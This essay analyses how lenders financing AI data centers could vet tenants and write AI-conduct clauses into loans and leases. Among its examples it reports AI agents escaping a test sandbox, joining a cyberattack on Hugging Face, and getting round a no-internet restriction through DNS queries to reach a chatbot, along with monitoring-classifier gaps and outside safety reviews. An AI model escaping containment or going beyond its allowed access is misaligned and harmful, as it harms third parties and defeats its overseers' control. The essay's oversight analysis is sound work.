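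The White House accord of September 2026 should eventually add audits to what a lender can check. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. The companies later agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they aim to have a committee of independent directors review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. A lender closing a loan this winter could confirm that a tenant had hired an auditor, but would probably have no findings to read.

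The lender should record a date and a model name for every piece of evidence, because old evidence can look better than it is. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international disclosure scheme, OpenAI describes how more than 100 outside testers examined GPT-4o before its launch in 2024. A lender can learn little from that answer about OpenAI's practice in late 2026.

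### Grading and deciding

The lender grades each question as supported, mixed, contradicted or unknown. It should keep "unknown" separate from "contradicted", because a company may have good practices that outsiders haven't seen. It should also avoid averaging the grades, because an average would let six well-written policies offset a stolen model.

A simple rule would then be enough for most cases. In the high tier, a single "contradicted" grade holds up the loan until the tenant produces a plan to fix the problem and an outside reviewer finds it credible. If there are two or more "unknown" grades, the lender asks the tenant more questions. If the tenant refuses to answer, the lender treats the refusal as a reason to decline the loan or ask for stronger terms. Someone outside the deal team should make the decision, since the deal team earns its bonus by closing the loan.

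The scheduled repeat reviews will miss sudden changes, so a new review should also take place within about 30 days of events such as a change of major compute user, a serious incident, an order from a court or regulator, or a new model that reaches the highest danger level in the developer's own framework.

### OpenAI's public record

Suppose OpenAI wants to rent an entire campus for training. Its written limits are easy to find in its governance framework, which counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage as severe harm. The framework also sets tiers of model ability for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. Its tiers for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, are mostly exploratory.

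OpenAI has also applied its limits when doing so was inconvenient. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires it to protect a Critical model during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

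OpenAI's record on safeguards is bad. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that in July thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. Hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. It paused training for two weeks and announced stronger security on 18 August.

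On 20 September another agent, working on a search task without internet access, reached a public chatbot by sending queries through a DNS resolver, the service that turns web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI paused its most capable models again. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause ended on 1 October, and frontier training now runs without live internet access.

A pause is hard to grade because it shows both that something went wrong and that the company was willing to stop. Marking a tenant down for pausing would give it a reason to keep training or to keep quiet. The lender should therefore grade the failure and the response separately. The grade for OpenAI's safeguards is "contradicted", because agents escaped again a month after the company announced improvements. Its response is graded "mixed", because it stopped work and published technical reports, but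 the public learned of the earlier incidents bit by bit over two months.

The pause would have cost the lender nothing directly, because the tenant would owe rent even if every machine stood idle. Eleven days of net rent on the hypothetical building comes to about $35 million.

The full extent of the September incidents is unclear. The research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not replied to Kahn's questions about it. Outsiders also can't tell which of these events OpenAI reported to California, or which buildings the escaped agents were running in.

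A lender would most want to know whether the new controls will hold. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The work had only just begun, so the rating for outside checks is "mixed" for now.

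### Anthropic's public record

Anthropic did not pause training that summer. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A lender can't conclude much from this, because the lack of a pause would look the same from outside whether the guardrails worked or had failed without anyone noticing.

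Anthropic publishes far more about its own risks than a lender would usually see. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes sections on model misalignment, containment and the monitoring of models that employees use. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the report's length as 186 pages and highlights changes since the February report. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters against misuse, which affected its chemical and biological safeguards. The evidence contradicts any claim that the safeguards were fully working during those months.

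METR reviewed parts of both reports. METR (2026) agreed with the February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR reached the same conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. A lender who read only the headline would have seen an endorsement and missed METR's serious doubts about the company's reasoning.

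The November review also reached mixed conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the August report. In the public one, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. This doesn't make the public wording false, but a lender relying on it would have thought the company was further from two than it was. The finding matters to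 a lender mainly as evidence of how well Anthropic assesses itself, and the record on that is mixed.

A separate METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), addressed the speed of research directly. Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR worked from records and interviews and did not request access to the unreleased models. According to the study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. A lender can't learn from the public version what that evidence was, or how an unreleased model would behave in the data center it was financing.

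The table shows both companies' grades as of early December 2026. The grades are one reading of the public record, and a lender could reasonably set several of them one step higher or lower.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits | Supported | Supported |
| Testing | Supported | Mixed |
| Working safeguards | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Response to incidents | Mixed | Mixed |
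| Power to stop | Supported | Unknown |
| Outside checks | Mixed | Supported, with heavy redaction |
| Obeying the law | Unknown until courts rule on the state lawsuits | Mixed, after the copyright settlement |

Anthropic gets an "unknown" on the power to stop because it describes internal reviews but has no public case of one halting a training run. Under the rule for high-tier sites, the lender would hold a loan to either Anthropic or OpenAI until that company had produced a plan for fixing its safeguards and an outside reviewer had found the plan credible. The two companies share a grade even though OpenAI's agents attacked other organizations, while the blogger describes Anthropic's problem as a gap in its filters. The lender should therefore record how serious each failure was as well as the grade.

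The comparison also favors secretive companies. Both developers would have looked better if they had published less. A third developer with no outside reviews might get nothing worse than an "unknown", so the lender should not treat missing evidence as a pass.

### Hidden users and changing workloads

A tenant can defeat the check by concealing who uses the building. It may rent through a shell company, or a cloud company may not ask its customers whom they serve. Egan and Heim also warn of "structuring", which bank customers invented when banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. To avoid the reports, customers split large sums into smaller ones. An AI developer could likewise divide a project among several cloud companies to stay below each provider's threshold.

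Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to spot such customers, although US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. A lender can partly solve the problem itself by requiring the tenant to name every user above the cut-off and report changes, much as Purush expected operators in Southeast Asia to do. It can also compare the tenant's answers with chip orders and power contracts. If a cloud company claims to serve hundreds of small customers but has ordered one enormous connected cluster, the lender should ask why.

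A lender would find it harder to track what a tenant uses a building for than who the tenant is. The same tenant, under the same lease, may run a chatbot there in March and train its successor in June. Even the cloud company may not know, since some offer "confidential computing" that prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim propose watching the type of cluster, the networking between chips and the hours of use, which tend to differ between training and everyday operation. The tenant could give this information to an outside reviewer without revealing the customer's code, and the reviewer would tell the lender only whether the building still belonged in its tier. A simpler solution is to put any building that could easily switch to frontier training in the high tier from the start, though this would lead to some unnecessary reviews.

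### Redactions

When a developer redacts the evidence, a lender has to trust the evaluator. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". How much trust is reasonable depends partly on the terms of each review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it made no redactions. A favorable review is weaker evidence when the developer could have vetoed it, because the public might never have seen an unfavorable one. For the November work, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether the missing material mattered to its findings.

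Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic to obtain the full evidence. Lenders still might not see the evidence that lawmakers obtained.

A lender could learn more by using a reviewer who reads the unredacted report under a confidentiality agreement and passes on only grades and a list of unresolved problems. Engineers already do something similar when they certify construction work for lenders. The AI developer would have to agree, and Anthropic's cooperation with METR suggests that at least one might. The grades could be inside information about a company with traded shares or bonds, so some investors would refuse to receive them. Banks usually manage this by separating employees who hold such information from those who trade.

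One reviewer could also serve many lenders, because most of the questions concern the whole company. If a review costs $2 million a year (an illustrative figure) and the cost is split evenly across ten loans, each loan's share is $200,000. That is well below the $600,000 that halving the conduct risk would save in the first year of the hypothetical loan with its backstop. But a mistake by that reviewer would affect every lender at once.

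### Box-ticking

The history of banks' customer checks gives some reason for pessimism. For more than a decade after reporting duties began in 1972, US regulators did not enforce them and banks mostly failed to comply. Reporting rose sharply only after Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, as Egan and Heim recount. Compliance has also been expensive. They cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. No regulator would enforce a voluntary tenant check, so a busy bank could easily reduce it to a form that the tenant's lawyers fill in.

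A form could go wrong by asking only whether the tenant has hired an external auditor. If all six companies keep their promises under the accord, they will all be able to answer yes by January, and a lender will learn almost nothing from the answer. The lender should ask what the auditor was allowed to examine, what it found and what the company changed as a result. For training, the lender could ask for structured safety documentation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce this before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. OpenAI treats a full safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as something it is still working toward. A lender could reasonably accept a partial one that discloses its gaps.

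Lenders could also test the check on past events before relying on it. OpenAI would probably have passed a check of the public record in June 2026, because it had a published framework and had taken part in METR's spring assessment. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later. If the check were repeated only yearly, that pass would have stood until June 2027, while a review triggered by the incident would have reached the lender's decision-makers by late summer, before the second escape.

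## Putting conduct terms into the loan and the lease

A know-your-tenant check gives a lender information, but the lender needs contract terms to act on it after the loan closes. The project company could promise in the loan agreement that its tenant will test and secure its AI models carefully, but that promise would not bind the tenant.

Only the project company would be in breach, for tenant's conduct that it can barely see and cannot control. A sensible borrower would refuse those terms and offer a narrower promise to put certain duties in the lease and enforce them, both of which it can do. A lender can then reach the tenant through flow-down into the lease, a direct agreement with the tenant, or both.

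### Flow-down into the lease

Flow-down needs a matching promise in each contract. The project company promises the lender that the lease will contain a conduct clause, and the tenant agrees to that clause in the lease. If the tenant is a cloud company, the lease must also require it to put the clause in its contract with the compute user. At Lake Mariner, Anthropic would have to agree to the clause in its contract with Fluidstack, and Fluidstack would have to agree to it in its lease with TeraWulf's project companies. If Fluidstack left the clause out of its contract with Anthropic, the lender could object to the omission but not to anything Anthropic did.

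Only the project company, as landlord, could enforce the lease's conduct clause, and it might prefer to keep its only tenant happy. The loan agreement should therefore stop the company from waiving or weakening the clause without the lender's consent. Lenders already ask for similar rights. Skadden's *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (2025) lists consent to changes in material project contracts among the protections for lenders to a holding company.

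Conduct terms could go in a master service agreement instead of the lease for each building. According to the law firm BCLP, tenants with many sites increasingly sign these agreements, which put security standards and data-protection duties in one document and the details of each site elsewhere. The tenant could then make one company-wide promise about its conduct instead of a slightly different one for each site.

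Clifford Chance recommends putting the landlord's service levels in a separate operating agreement, so that a service failure does not reduce the rent that lenders rely on. A separate conduct agreement could protect the rent in the same way. The tenant would owe its full rent whatever happened under the conduct agreement, and the landlord would give up the threat of eviction, which it would rarely use.

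The tenant usually signs the lease before the developer has its loan. After that, Clifford Chance warns, developers and their lawyers "no longer hold the pen". A lender that first mentioned conduct at closing would be asking the tenant to reopen a finished negotiation. It would do better to publish a standard clause that developers could put in their first draft of a lease. Developers are used to drafting with lenders in mind, and Sahotay (2026) observed after an industry conference that the financing structure increasingly determines how they must write the customer's lease.

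### A direct agreement with the tenant

In data-center lending, the direct agreement is usually a subordination, non-disturbance and attornment agreement (SNDA). Torys' *SNDA agreements in data centre finance* (2025) explains the three terms. The tenant accepts that the lender's claim on the building ranks ahead of the lease. The lender promises not to disturb the tenant's use of the building if it forecloses. The tenant agrees to accept whoever owns the building after a foreclosure as its landlord.

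The agreement's standard terms don't cover the tenant's conduct, but a lender could add a page in which the tenant promises to send incident reports to an outside reviewer and give that reviewer access to its records. The lender would then have its own right to the information, even if the landlord did nothing.

The tenant has a strong reason to sign the agreement, because it keeps valuable equipment on someone else's property and wants the lender's promise not to disturb its tenancy. Norton Rose Fulbright estimates that the servers and chips in an AI data center are usually worth about four times as much as the building. The lender needs the agreement too. Clifford Chance reports that a bond is rated lower under Moody's method without one. A&O Shearman, another law firm, describes a similar tension between lenders, who want supervision and the right to step into contracts, and large cloud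 tenants, who want freedom to operate.

Tenants already screen the landlord's side. Torys notes that the data-center version of the agreement typically requires any new owner to be a qualified operator or to hire one. Applied Digital's *Datacenter Lease* (2025), under which CoreWeave rents a building, defines an acceptable counterparty on the landlord's side as one that is not a competitor of CoreWeave, opposing it in a major lawsuit, or under sanctions. A lender that asked about the tenant's record would be making a similar but much more intrusive request.

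A lender should probably use both a lease clause and a direct agreement. The lease clause stays in force when the lenders change, which matters for a bridge loan that the borrower expects to repay within a year. The direct agreement gives better access to information, but new lenders would have to take it over or sign their own.

### Clauses that give the lender information

The closest published model for conduct terms is Goulston & Storrs' *Lenders Beware*, a law firm's note on lending to companies that build or depend on AI. It suggests terms on how the borrower obtained its data, known misuse of its models, serious failures, and internal governance. The firm doubts that such terms will become a uniform standard soon. The terms are meant for a borrower that uses AI itself, so a data-center lender would have to pass them down to the tenant.

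The sample clauses below run from mildest to most severe. "Framework" means the tenant's published safety framework, and "Reviewer" means the outside expert who sees confidential evidence on the lenders' behalf. The mildest clause is a statement of fact at signing:

> The Tenant has published a Framework and has told the Reviewer about every Serious Incident in the past 24 months.

The tenant breaches this clause only if the statement was false on the day it signed. The Reviewer can confirm the first half of the statement in minutes and compare the second half with court records and press reports, but would miss an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. The tenant's lawyers would probably try to add "to its knowledge" and define that as the knowledge of a few named executives. The lender could accept that if those executives included the head of security.

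A promise to obey the law continues after signing:

> The Tenant will obey the AI and export-control laws that apply to it. A breach occurs when a court or regulator makes a final finding that the Tenant violated one of these laws.

Without the second sentence, a lender might claim a breach as soon as a state sued the tenant. The sentence means the lender may have to wait years for a court or regulator to establish a violation, but no banker has to judge the tenant's AI practice. The tenant would try to limit the promise to material breaches, and perhaps to activities in this one building. The export-control terms that Citi and JPMorgan sought from Bridge are of this type. This kind of clause doesn't cover conduct that is reckless but legal.

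A reporting duty covers more of that conduct:

> The Tenant will report any Serious Incident to the Reviewer within 15 days of discovering it, with a copy of anything it has sent to a regulator.

The lease would have to define "serious incident". One workable definition would include the theft of model weights, a model acting outside its permitted environment, and the failure of a major safeguard for more than 30 days. This definition would have covered both the July escape of OpenAI's agents and the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters. A tenant would breach the clause by reporting an incident late, not by having one, because treating the incident itself as a breach would give the tenant a reason to hide it.

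Only the tenant knows about most incidents at first, so the Reviewer might learn of an unreported incident months later, from a regulator, a journalist or the next audit. The tenant would worry that its reports could leak, move its share price or help people who are suing it. Sending them to one Reviewer instead of every lender would reduce that risk. Lenders already receive some reports of this kind, since data-center operators usually have to disclose major incidents related to key customer agreements (Clifford Chance, 2024).

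An audit right lets the Reviewer look for what the tenant has not reported:

> Once a year, and after any Serious Incident, the Tenant will give the Reviewer the records and interviews needed to check whether the Tenant follows its Framework.

TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025) offers a working example of audit terms, although they bind the landlord. It covers a campus in Abernathy, Texas, that Fluidstack rents with Google's support. Google can ask for an independent audit of the landlord's compliance with the lease up to twice a year. The landlord must fix any material breach within 60 days of receiving notice of the findings, and refusing access or documents is itself a material breach. That last rule would be worth copying for tenants, because otherwise a tenant that had broken the terms could refuse the audit and argue that nobody had proved a breach.

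AI developers would object that an audit exposes trade secrets and creates a security risk. They could reasonably ask to approve the Reviewer, keep sensitive records on their own premises, and undergo one audit for all their lenders. A lender should not let them veto the findings.

### Clauses that cost money

The next three clauses have financial consequences. The mildest is a condition on each drawing, which creates a drawstop:

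> The Lenders need not fund a drawing while a report is overdue or a Serious Failure has no repair plan that the Reviewer has approved.

The lenders would check this whenever the project company asked for money, using a certificate from the Reviewer alongside the engineer's certificate of construction progress. The developer might resist harder than the tenant, because builders stop work when nobody pays them. The developer would ask the lenders to keep paying for work already done, and they should probably agree. The clause is useful only during construction, since the lenders have nothing left to withhold after the last loan drawdown.

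An interest-rate step can apply for the whole life of the loan:

> The interest rate rises by 0.10 percentage points while the Reviewer lists an overdue repair.

On the hypothetical $8 billion loan, the step costs $8 million in the first full year, or about 0.7% of the $1.15 billion net rent, and less as the borrower repays the debt. The step is small for this market. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), for a $3.1 billion loan to one of its subsidiaries, sets a margin of 4.50 percentage points above SOFR, 45 times the step.

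The project company owes this extra interest even though the tenant caused it. Unless the lease passes the charge through, the tenant pays nothing and the owner loses about 2.7% of the $0.30 billion left over each year. Passing it through would be simple to administer, since tenants with triple-net leases already pay other costs on top of rent. The tenant would object that it did not take out the loan and that the lenders profit when the Reviewer finds a fault. The lenders could answer the second objection by letting the tenant spend the money on repairing the fault.

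Lenders could choose a larger step, but a large one makes sense only if the tenant pays it. One percentage point would cost $80 million in the first year, or 7% of the net rent. If the project company had to pay that, the debt service cover ratio would fall from 1.35 to about 1.24, and the lenders would be weakening their own loan.

The most severe clause creates an event of default, a breach that lets lenders demand early repayment or take over the project:

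> An Event of Default occurs if the Tenant refuses an audit for 90 days after notice and the Borrower fails to use its rights under the Lease.

Under this wording, the project company defaults on the loan only if the tenant refuses and the company fails to take the steps that the lease allows. The lenders can verify the refusal from the Reviewer's record and the company's response from the landlord's letters. Without the second condition, the developer would risk losing its building over a dispute about someone else's models.

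The tenant would try to keep its conduct out of the default terms. Morgan Lewis (2025) describes a landlord's right to terminate a data-center lease, even after a tenant default, as a major negotiating point. Bond buyers might take the tenant's side, since conduct terms would add a new way for a building with a steady rent to end up in default.

### Promises a reviewer can test

A tenant's promise to "develop AI responsibly" would be quick to draft but hard to enforce. The tenant might gladly agree to it, because nobody could show that it had broken the promise. One expert might think it irresponsible to train a model more capable than any existing one, while another might think it irresponsible to fall behind less careful rivals, and the contract would give no way to settle the disagreement. A lender that declared a default on this basis could easily lose in court, so it probably would not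 try.

"Maintains its published safety framework" is much better. The Reviewer can keep a dated copy from signing and compare it with the current one. For each model released since then, the Reviewer can also check whether the developer ran the tests that its framework required before release. Two reviewers with the same records should usually reach the same answer. Goulston & Storrs suggest a promise to maintain "reasonable" AI governance, which falls between the two because a reviewer could at least compare the tenant with similar companies.

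| Vague promise | Version that a reviewer can test |
|---|---|
| Develops AI responsibly | Completes the tests in its Framework before each release |
| Takes security seriously | Has an outside security audit each year and fixes serious findings within 90 days |
| Cooperates with lenders | Answers the Reviewer's questions within ten business days |

Sahotay notes that lenders may refuse to finance a contract for more than 100 megawatts on terms they would accept for 5 or 10, because any ambiguity at that scale becomes a serious credit concern. A conduct clause that nobody could interpret would therefore worry the lenders' own credit staff as well as the tenant.

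Even the better promise has loopholes. A tenant could argue that it "maintains" a framework by leaving the document on its website. It could also rewrite the framework the week before a release and then follow the weaker version. Fixing the text at signing would prevent that, but a 15-year lease would then tie the tenant to tests that might be obsolete within a year. A fuller clause could deal with both problems:

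> The Tenant will publish and follow its Framework. It will give the Reviewer 30 days' notice of any change to the Framework, and the Reviewer will report whether the change weakens it.

A clause that is easy to test can still be useless if the framework requires little, because even a reckless developer can comply fully. The lender has to judge the framework's quality before signing, while it can still decline the loan.

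### A missed report, step by step

Suppose the hypothetical campus is still under construction. The lenders have paid out $5 billion and have committed to lend another $3 billion in monthly instalments. In a different data center, one of the tenant's AI agents escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers. The tenant doesn't tell anyone outside its own company.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
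| 0 | The tenant discovers the escape |
| 15 | The deadline for reporting it passes |
| 40 | A newspaper reveals the escape, and the Reviewer alerts the lenders |
| 42 | The lenders notify the project company, which notifies the tenant and the guarantor |
| 102 | The tenant's 60-day cure period under the lease ends |
| 132 | The project company's 90-day cure period under the loan ends |

The notices have to go to the right companies. Under the TeraWulf agreement, the landlord must notify Google before seeking to end Fluidstack's lease over a default, and Google then has the right to fix the default itself. Google could easily pay overdue rent, but it could hardly write an incident report for Anthropic or repair Anthropic's safeguards.

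A cure period is time to fix a breach before the other side can use its stronger remedies. The tenant can cure a late report by sending it, but it can't undo the escape, so the contract should count a repair plan as a cure for the underlying failure if the Reviewer approves it and the tenant meets the plan's deadlines. Morgan Lewis says tenants may request longer cure periods and extra notices because they have invested so much in the building. The loan should give the project company a longer cure period than the lease gives the tenant. If both had 60 days, the project company could be in default before it had any right to act against the tenant.

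The drawstop takes effect much earlier. Under the sample wording, the lenders may withhold the next instalment as soon as the report is overdue, without waiting for a cure period to end. They then vote on whether to waive the condition, which commonly requires the agreement of lenders who hold more than half the debt. CoreWeave's loan has 13 joint bookrunners, the banks that organize the lending. If 13 lenders held equal shares, seven would have to agree.

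Under the voting rule, a drawstop keeps the money frozen unless seven lenders vote to release it, while the loan continues unless seven vote for acceleration, the demand for immediate repayment of the whole loan. If five of the thirteen lenders never reply, seven of the remaining eight must agree before anything changes. Failure to reply therefore helps stricter lenders keep a drawstop in place but makes it harder for them to accelerate the loan.

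Most lenders would probably waive the condition once the tenant had sent its report and a credible plan, though they might ask for a fee or an extra audit in return. A lender that held 5% of the loan and cared a great deal about AI safety could vote against the waiver, but the others could easily outvote it. Some of the others might also favor the waiver because they hope to arrange the tenant's next share sale.

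A long drawstop can hurt the lenders. Each month of delay in finishing the campus postpones about $96 million of net rent. If the project company misses its handover date, the tenant whose breach caused the drawstop may gain the right to leave the lease. The contract could prevent this by extending the handover date for any delay that the tenant's breach causes.

Acceleration would make things worse, because the project company has spent the $5 billion on an unfinished campus and cannot repay it. Some agreements also add a charge, such as CoreWeave's loan, which requires a premium if the lenders accelerate within three years of signing. In the first year, the premium is a make-whole payment, which broadly compensates lenders for lost interest. It falls to 2% of the debt in the second year and 1% in the third. At 2%, the project company would owe another $100 million that it did not have.

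Norton Rose Fulbright notes that lenders on a portfolio loan must also decide whether a default at one project should stop drawings or trigger a default at all of them. The firm says this depends on how important the failing project is. That test works poorly for conduct, because a careless AI tenant is just as careless in a minor building as in a major one. Linking the buildings would put more pressure on the tenant, but it would also make lenders more afraid to use the clause.

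### Why lenders would rarely evict a paying tenant

Suppose the building is finished and the tenant pays on time but keeps breaking its conduct promises. Removing the tenant could cost $1.15 billion in net rent for each year the building stands empty. That is as much as the 0.10% rate step would bring in over 144 years, even if the debt never shrank. The project company would also miss $851 million of loan payments.

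Eviction would make financial sense for lenders only if they saw more than a one-in-three chance of the tenant collapsing within the year. Evicting the tenant would lead to $851 million of missed payments, while a collapse in the first year would cost lenders $2.4 billion, on the earlier assumption that they lose 30% of the debt. The comparison is rough, since they might eventually recover some of the missed payments.

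DLA Piper (2025) reports that several tenants ended or withdrew from major leases that year, leaving developers with unoccupied data centers and lenders with greater exposure. Those tenants chose to leave, and a lender would hesitate to create the same problem by forcing a tenant out.

Evicting a paying tenant over reckless AI development could also end the credit support behind the lender's loan, along with the rent. At Abernathy, Google is backing $1.3 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations on a 168-megawatt project, according to Paul, Weiss, a law firm that advised TeraWulf. If Fluidstack stops paying or becomes insolvent and nobody finds a new tenant, Google must generally take over the lease or pay a termination fee. If the landlord ends the lease over any other default, Google can choose whether to take it over. If it declines, its support ends and it owes no fee.

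The outcome might be better where computing space is scarce. Google might want the building for itself, which would give the lenders a much stronger tenant, although the agreement has separate rent terms for a takeover. A lender with a replacement tenant already waiting could make a believable threat, but few lenders could count on finding one for a campus built to a single developer's design.

The non-disturbance promise also restricts the lenders. Clifford Chance advises making the promise depend on the tenant continuing to pay rent. If the lenders foreclosed because of a tenant's record on AI safety, they would take the building from its owner, but the tenant could normally stay as long as it paid. The lenders could try to make the promise depend on conduct too, but a tenant with billions of dollars of chips in the building would be unwise to agree.

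A threat works only if the tenant believes the lender would carry it out. The table compares the main remedies on the hypothetical loan.

| Remedy | Cost to the lenders | Who feels it first |
|---|---|---|
| Extra audit | Almost none if the tenant pays | Tenant |
| 0.10% rate step | None if the borrower can pay it | Owner, or tenant if the lease passes it on |
| Holding back the owner's surplus | None | Owner, at about $25 million a month |
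| One-month drawstop | Later completion, with $96 million of net rent postponed | Developer, then tenant |
| Eviction | Up to $851 million of missed payments a year | Tenant |

Withholding surplus cash from the project's owner is an underrated remedy for a conduct breach. Skadden lists limits on payments to owners among the protections for holding-company lenders. If a breach froze those payments, the owner would have a reason to keep pressing the tenant to fix it. Lenders would readily use the clause because they would hold more cash against the debt. But the tenant would feel the pressure only through its landlord, and a very large tenant might ignore it.

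Early remedies are more believable because the lender has less to lose by using them. Before closing, a lender that walks away loses fees and some work. During construction, it can delay an instalment. Once the tenant has moved in, a threat to end the lease is mostly a bluff, and the tenant's lawyers will recognize it as one. A lender should therefore get the tenant to fix the worst problems before closing and rely afterwards on reports, audits and modest charges that it would actually impose.

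### The record of sustainability-linked loans

Lenders have already tried tying interest rates to borrowers' conduct. A sustainability-linked loan is a general-purpose loan whose rate changes when the borrower meets or misses environmental or social targets. Proximo reports that Serverfarm, a data-center company, amended a $1.6 billion credit facility to link its price to environmental targets, after committing to improve power efficiency by more than 15% by 2033. A landlord has considerable influence over its building's efficiency, but far less over how a tenant trains AI.

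The rate changes are often tiny. Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *ESG Lending*, describe a loan to the packaging company Crown Holdings whose rate moved by 0.025 percentage points when its sustainability rating changed by one notch. A loan to the computer maker HP had a rate that would rise five times as much, by 0.125 points, after a one-notch credit downgrade. On the hypothetical $8 billion loan, a move the size of Crown's would change the annual interest by $2 million.

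Kim and colleagues studied 1,831 of these loans from 2016 to 2021. Borrowers tended to have good environmental and social scores beforehand, and on average their scores did not improve afterwards. For 37% of the loans, they could find no public information about measurable targets or how the targets affected the price. The environmental and social performance of borrowers with these loans got significantly worse, while borrowers with published targets maintained theirs. Borrowers also paid up to 0.18 percentage points more than on comparable ordinary loans, mostly in fees, so many were probably paying for the label rather than the chance of a lower rate.

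Some evidence is more favorable. Kim and colleagues cite a study that found improvement at European companies after such loans. *Do sustainable loans deliver?* (de Novellis, Perdichizzi and Stella, 2026) found no significant fall in emissions after sustainability-linked loans, but environmental ratings were better after loans with measurable targets than after the rest. It did find large emission cuts after green loans, which restrict the money to environmental projects. The sample included only 30 green loans, however, and the paper cautions against reading the differences as strictly causal.

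A lender can't easily apply the green-loan approach to AI conduct. With a green loan, it can require the project company to spend the money on an efficient cooling system and then inspect the system, but a loan for a building can't pay for a careful decision about releasing a model. The lender could earmark money for physical security at the site, which would help protect model weights stored there but not those in the tenant's other buildings.

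Banks also tend to choose borrowers that need little correction. *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?* (Du, Harford and Shin, 2026) compared companies that took sustainability-linked loans with similar companies that took ordinary ones. Those with sustainability-linked loans defaulted less, but mainly because banks had picked safer companies. Banks that made these loans early attracted deposits, while banks that made them later lost deposits as concern about greenwashing grew. A bank that advertised "AI safety-linked" loans with trivial targets could expect similar suspicion.

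Byrne's *Sustainable Lending Weathers Market Slowdown* counts 486 sustainability-linked loans in 2025, 42% fewer than the year before, and notes that compliance often costs more than the borrower saves by meeting a target. An AI developer would compare the same costs and savings. If an annual audit cost it $2 million and a 0.10-point discount for good conduct saved it $8 million on one large loan, the terms could be worth accepting. On a $1 billion loan, the same discount would save only $1 million, less than the cost of the audit.

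Better drafting can help. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, found in *The sustainability-linked loans market* (2025) that borrowers had moved from many disjointed targets to two or three that mattered to their business, and that some banks had refused to arrange loans with weak targets. The rewards and penalties were still "de minimis". It also found that banks occasionally removed the sustainability label from a loan when the borrower might breach its terms or the loan no longer met the bank's standards. A lender could remove a safety label in the same way without losing any rent, and the tenant might find the announcement more embarrassing than an $8 million charge.

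## What the law requires, permits and discourages

US law requires lenders to look into a tenant's conduct in only two areas, sanctions and export controls. A lender may ask anything about AI safety and decline a project over the answers, but federal and state measures against "debanking" (cutting off customers for their views or line of business) discourage large banks from doing so.

### Sanctions and the ban on financing a violation

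Sanctions law bars a US lender from dealing with anyone on the Treasury's list of blocked persons, or with a company in which blocked persons together own 50% or more. The lender can owe a penalty even if it did not know the tenant was blocked. A tenant check that recorded only owners of 25% or more could therefore miss a blocked tenant. If three blocked investors each held 20%, the check would record none of them, though together they would own 60%.

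A lender's liability under export controls depends on what it knows. General Prohibition Ten of the Export Administration Regulations bars anyone from financing a controlled item while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. The prohibition applies to controlled chips wherever they are, so a bank in Paris or Singapore can violate it too. Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate refusal to investigate, so not asking who will use the chips is a poor defense.

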